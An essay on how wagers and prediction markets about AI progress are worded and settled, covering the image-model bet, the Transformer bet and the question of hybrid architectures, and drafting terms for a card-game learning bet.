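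In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander describes how the bet ended. By late 2024 he thought a newer version of Imagen had scored three out of five, but Chen no longer answered messages, so nobody could confirm it. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

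The rule of ten pictures per prompt made the test easier to pass than either side seems to have noticed at first. A model that gets any single picture right 20% of the time would pass at least three of the five prompts only 6% of the time with one picture per prompt, but 99% of the time with ten. Vitor later agreed that the rule had made the test too easy.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the result but disputed Alexander's conclusion from it. He argued in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and that developers can patch any known failure without solving the general problem. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure, with a longer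 prompt involving a fox, a raven and a newspaper, but attributed it to something like limited working memory.

I think Marcus is right about the prompts, but GPT-4o succeeded on all five at the first attempt, which makes pure memorisation less likely than he implies. The original disagreement was about whether the usual methods would be enough or AI needed something fundamentally new, but the bet's terms didn't cover how the winning model worked, what data it had learned from or how much compute it had used.

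### Is a hybrid a Transformer?

The fourth bet is about a method. Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at Databricks, bet the researcher Sasha Rush that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks. According to TubeGraph, which summarises podcasts, Frankle reasons that developers still train something close to the 2017 design despite the many changes researchers have proposed since, which suggests that the design is hard to improve on.

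As of 5 December 2026, the bet has less than four weeks to run. On a 2024 Metaculus question about the same proposition, forecasters at one point gave Frankle's side a 90% chance, and by late 2025 Metaculus showed 98%. The site plans to resolve its question on 2 January.

Much of the remaining risk in settling the bet comes from the term "Transformer-like". Hybrid models keep some attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent ones. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, carefully compares a hybrid with an ordinary transformer with 7 billion weights. The hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet recurrent layers for every attention layer, but otherwise closely follows the transformer. It reached the same MMLU score after training on 49% fewer tokens. Both designs train at the same speed, so the hybrid needed about half the compute.

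Hybrids have also topped at least one leaderboard. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI announced a model with 2.8 trillion weights built on a recurrent form of attention. SemiAnalysis, which tracks AI hardware and models, counts 69 layers with recurrent attention and 24 with full attention. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the model took first place in July on WebDev Arena, where people compare models' programming without knowing which model produced it, ahead of every closed model.

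It is unclear whether a Transformer-like model won that contest. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need*, which mirrors the wager, asked about hybrids and complained that the linked terms contained no details. One trader who had spoken to Rush reported that a mixture-of-experts model counts as long as each expert is a transformer. That doesn't settle whether a model counts if three quarters of its layers are not transformer layers.

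Other markets have drawn the line in different places:

| Market | What counts as a different architecture | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026* | One at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks | Probably still a transformer |
| *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027* | Anything not based on transformers, or a significant fusion of a transformer with other components | Probably different |

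The first of these, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026*, also resolves in favour of transformers if the contest is too close to call. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* takes a third approach by listing the components a transformer-like model must have and the modifications it may have. A list is the safest of the three because a judge can compare it with a published design, but it doesn't help if the leading model's developer keeps the design secret.

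This bet comes closest to testing why AI improves, but even a clear result could mislead. A trader in the first market in the table bet on transformers because developers were unlikely to pay for a giant training run on an untried architecture. If so, transformers could lead because they get the most compute, even if a better design exists that has been tried only at small scale. A win for hybrids would be ambiguous too. Moonshot says that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, but *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that this figure combines two architectural changes with a sparser mixture of experts and better data and training recipes. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) starts from the observation that nobody is sure which abilities or data produce hybrids' gains.

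### When the cause is part of the question

A few markets make the cause of AI progress part of the question. Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040* resolves yes only if, within one five-year period, better software makes AI at least 100 times as effective on a fixed hardware and training budget, and AI systems do most of the work of AI research (roughly 50 to 80% or more). If AI improves rapidly but nobody can tell whether the feedback loop between better software and automated research was a major cause, the market defaults to no.

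Defaulting to no when the evidence is unclear keeps extra spending on compute from producing a yes, but it also means that the price reflects the chance that such an explosion both happens and can be clearly shown. A trader who sees a 40% chance of the explosion, and a 70% chance that the evidence would be clear if it happened, should pay only 28%. A no in 2040 could mean that there was no explosion, or that there was one and researchers still disagree about its cause.

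The first condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. A hundredfold gain in five years is 2.5-fold a year, well below Ho's best guess of tenfold a year for recent progress. Ordinary improvement could meet it, so the outcome depends mostly on the condition about AI research. The market's probability was 66% with only seven traders, so it is little more than a few people's opinion.

There appears to be no settled public bet on a capability arriving without additional training compute. The closest is an open Manifold market from the table above, *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027*, which lists much higher performance from the same amount of training data as an example of what would count. But a developer can use more compute on the same data by training a larger model or repeating the data more times. Anyone who wants to bet on fixed compute will therefore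 have to write the terms almost from scratch.

### Clauses that prevent disputes

The August 2026 growth bet uses a single official series for inflation-adjusted American GDP per person. Those who expect explosive growth win if the figure for any quarter is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak prevents a recovery from counting. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 80 and then rose to 95 within a year, it would have grown by 19% but still be below its peak. The terms also specify that only humans count as population, in case statisticians ever include AI systems.

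A bet needs more than a named source if that source can change. Alexander's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on how many people watched the Oscars, which the betting company Kalshi was to settle when a major news outlet published the figure. *The New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first. In another market, on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, the rules named the maps of a respected institute. Hours before the deadline, someone there altered the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and the market paid out based on the altered map. A benchmark leaderboard has the same weakness, so a score should have to stand for a few weeks before it settles a bet.

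In the growth bet, if the first figure shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for the government's third estimate. Revisions published after settlement don't change the result. Waiting delays settlement by a few weeks but removes the most predictable dispute.

It helps to name a judge when a bet is made, because no set of rules covers every case. More than $100 million once depended on whether a jacket worn by Ukraine's president was a suit. Alexander and Vitor's bet ended cleanly despite the false start because they had named Gwern as judge before any dispute arose. The growth bet leaves its arbiter to be chosen later, when the two sides may find it harder to agree on one. Chen's silence in late 2024 is a reason to name a deputy too. Letting a crowd decide isn't obviously safer. The betting site Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, and in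 March 2025 traders with money at stake pushed through a false "yes" on a minerals deal while the site's staff were away.

Barnett and Besiroglu excluded any result where test problems had been in the training data, but an outsider usually can't find that out. It works better to use new problems, which the olympiad provides every year. Christiano's rule that the system must exist beforehand means it can't have been trained on them. Where no such contest exists, the two sides can have someone write the test in secret and publish a hash of it, a short code calculated from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the test but lets both sides verify later that nobody changed it.

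**Undisclosed compute.** A bet that limits training compute needs a rule for models whose developers don't disclose how much they used. Christiano's presumption would count the missing figure against the side betting on AI. That would be harsh, because most leading developers publish no figure, and a bet that defaulted to no would mostly be a bet on disclosure. Accepting any model that nobody can prove is over the limit would be just as unfair to the other side. Christiano's rule for unclear grading, which settles the bet at a probability, is fairer and easy to apply to undisclosed compute.

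**Early concession.** Barnett paid one opponent nearly three years early and the other nearly seven. One of the winners accepted the money but wanted to be able to return it if the events didn't happen, so the terms should say that a concession is final. They should also say whether one partner can concede alone, as Barnett did nine months before Besiroglu.

**Payment when money may lose its value.** People who expect AI to end the world, or to make everyone rich, have little reason to want a payout afterwards. In a bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, Caplan therefore paid at the start, and Yudkowsky pays him back with winnings if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, someone who receives $100 now and owes $200 if the world survives breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. Commenters under Barnett and Besiroglu's offer suggested an equivalent loan. One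 also complained that their 2030 bet was a poor investment even for someone certain to win. Winning $500 on a stake of $1,500 after almost eight years is indeed a return of less than 4% a year.

The growth bet adjusts its payments for inflation, but money may still matter less to people who have become much richer. If MacAskill valued a dollar half as much in a world of explosive growth, his break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%. He has partly dealt with this by having any winnings go to a charity that works on risks from AI or other threats to humanity's survival. Nobody holds the stakes in escrow, so each side relies on the other's reputation.

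### A bet on the card games

Suppose that Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will pass the card-game test by the end of 2027, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. If Ann stakes $150 against Ben's $850, the break-even probability is 15% and each of them expects to gain $50. Here is a first draft of their terms:

1. **Result.** Ann wins if a model passes the test in clause 3 by 31 December 2027. Otherwise Ben wins.
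2. **Games.** A designer whom both accept writes two sets of fifteen card games and publishes a hash of each. Ann may nominate two released models. Each gets one attempt and its own set, because a developer could see the first set in its logs.
3. **Test.** Testers use the first ten games in the set on which the model starts below 60 points out of 100. The model practises them one after another, with no demonstrations from people or stronger models. Testers then delete its notes, transcripts and every other stored record. In fresh play it must keep at least 90% of its improvement, averaged over the ten games. Practice must have raised each score by at least 20 points, and general benchmark scores may fall by no more than 2%.
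4. **Control.** A named note-keeping model of December 2026 with fixed weights goes through the same steps. If it keeps more than 10% of its improvement, the deletion has failed and the testers start again with new games.
5. **Compute.** Training the model, including every later change to the weights of the tested copy, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counted by the ledger set out earlier.
6. **Judge.** Both sides name a judge and a deputy now. The judge's decision is final.
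7. **Payment.** The loser pays within 30 days. Either side may concede early, and a concession is final. They split the cost of testing.

The control in clause 4 takes little effort to run and detects more than it appears to. Because the control's weights are fixed, any real improvement that remains must come from records the testers missed. If Ann and Ben chose Cortex as the baseline instead, they would also need the training and sampling tests described earlier. Since the deadline is a year away, they can leave out adjustments for inflation.

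Now suppose that in May 2027 a company releases an assistant that learns by training a small file of extra weights for each user. The file stays on the company's servers and the assistant loads it at the start of every session. Ben calls the file a stored record, which the testers have to delete. Ann says that it is part of the weights, which is where the skill is meant to be. The draft supports both of them, much as "Transformer-like" supports both views of a hybrid. They can repair clause 3 by saying what stays:

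*Testers keep any trained weights that the model uses in calculating every token, including weights specific to one user. They delete all text, all saved results of processing text, and anything that the model searches or looks up.*

Ben might still think that a file of extra weights is just notes in another form. If so, he has to object or ask for better odds before he signs.

The second awkward outcome is a model that passes while its developer says nothing about compute. Epoch AI estimates the training run at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure "likely", which leaves a 31% chance that the true figure is above the ceiling. Under the draft, Ann would say that the best estimate is only half the limit, and Ben would say that nobody has shown the model to be within it. The repair has three steps:

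*The judge first asks the developer for a figure or an upper bound that covers every item in clause 5. If there is none, the judge uses Epoch AI's latest estimate based on hardware or on weights and training tokens, never one based on benchmark scores. The two sides then divide the $1,000 according to the probability that the model stayed under the ceiling.*

In this case Ann gets $690 and Ben gets $310. The rule excludes compute estimates based on benchmark scores because better methods would show up in them as extra compute. If no suitable estimate exists either, the judge has to supply the probability, and both sides should know that when they choose the judge.

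The third awkward outcome is a score of 88%. Ben has won on paper, but the test may be too noisy to say so. If each game's fresh-play score has a measurement error of 9 points, and practice had raised it by 20, then the share retained is uncertain by 45 percentage points for one game and by about 14 for the average of ten. A model that truly keeps 80% would pass 24% of the time, and one that truly keeps 95% would fail 36% of the time. To reduce the error of the average to 2 points, the testers need about 50 times as many rounds of fresh play. That is affordable, because fresh play requires no further training. The repaired clause reads:

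*Testers play enough rounds to bring the standard error of the average below 2 percentage points. If the result is between 87% and 93%, they play the same number again and use the combined average, which is final.*

With a margin that wide, a model that keeps 80% almost never passes, and one that keeps 95% fails less than 1% of the time.

The repairs also lower Ann's chance of winning. The 15% was a forecast that a model with this ability would exist, but the bet pays Ann only if she also nominates the right model, the company lets testers delete its records, and the compute evidence holds up. If there is a one-in-five chance that a real success would not count for reasons like these, her probability of winning falls to 12%, and the matching stakes are $120 from Ann and $880 from Ben.
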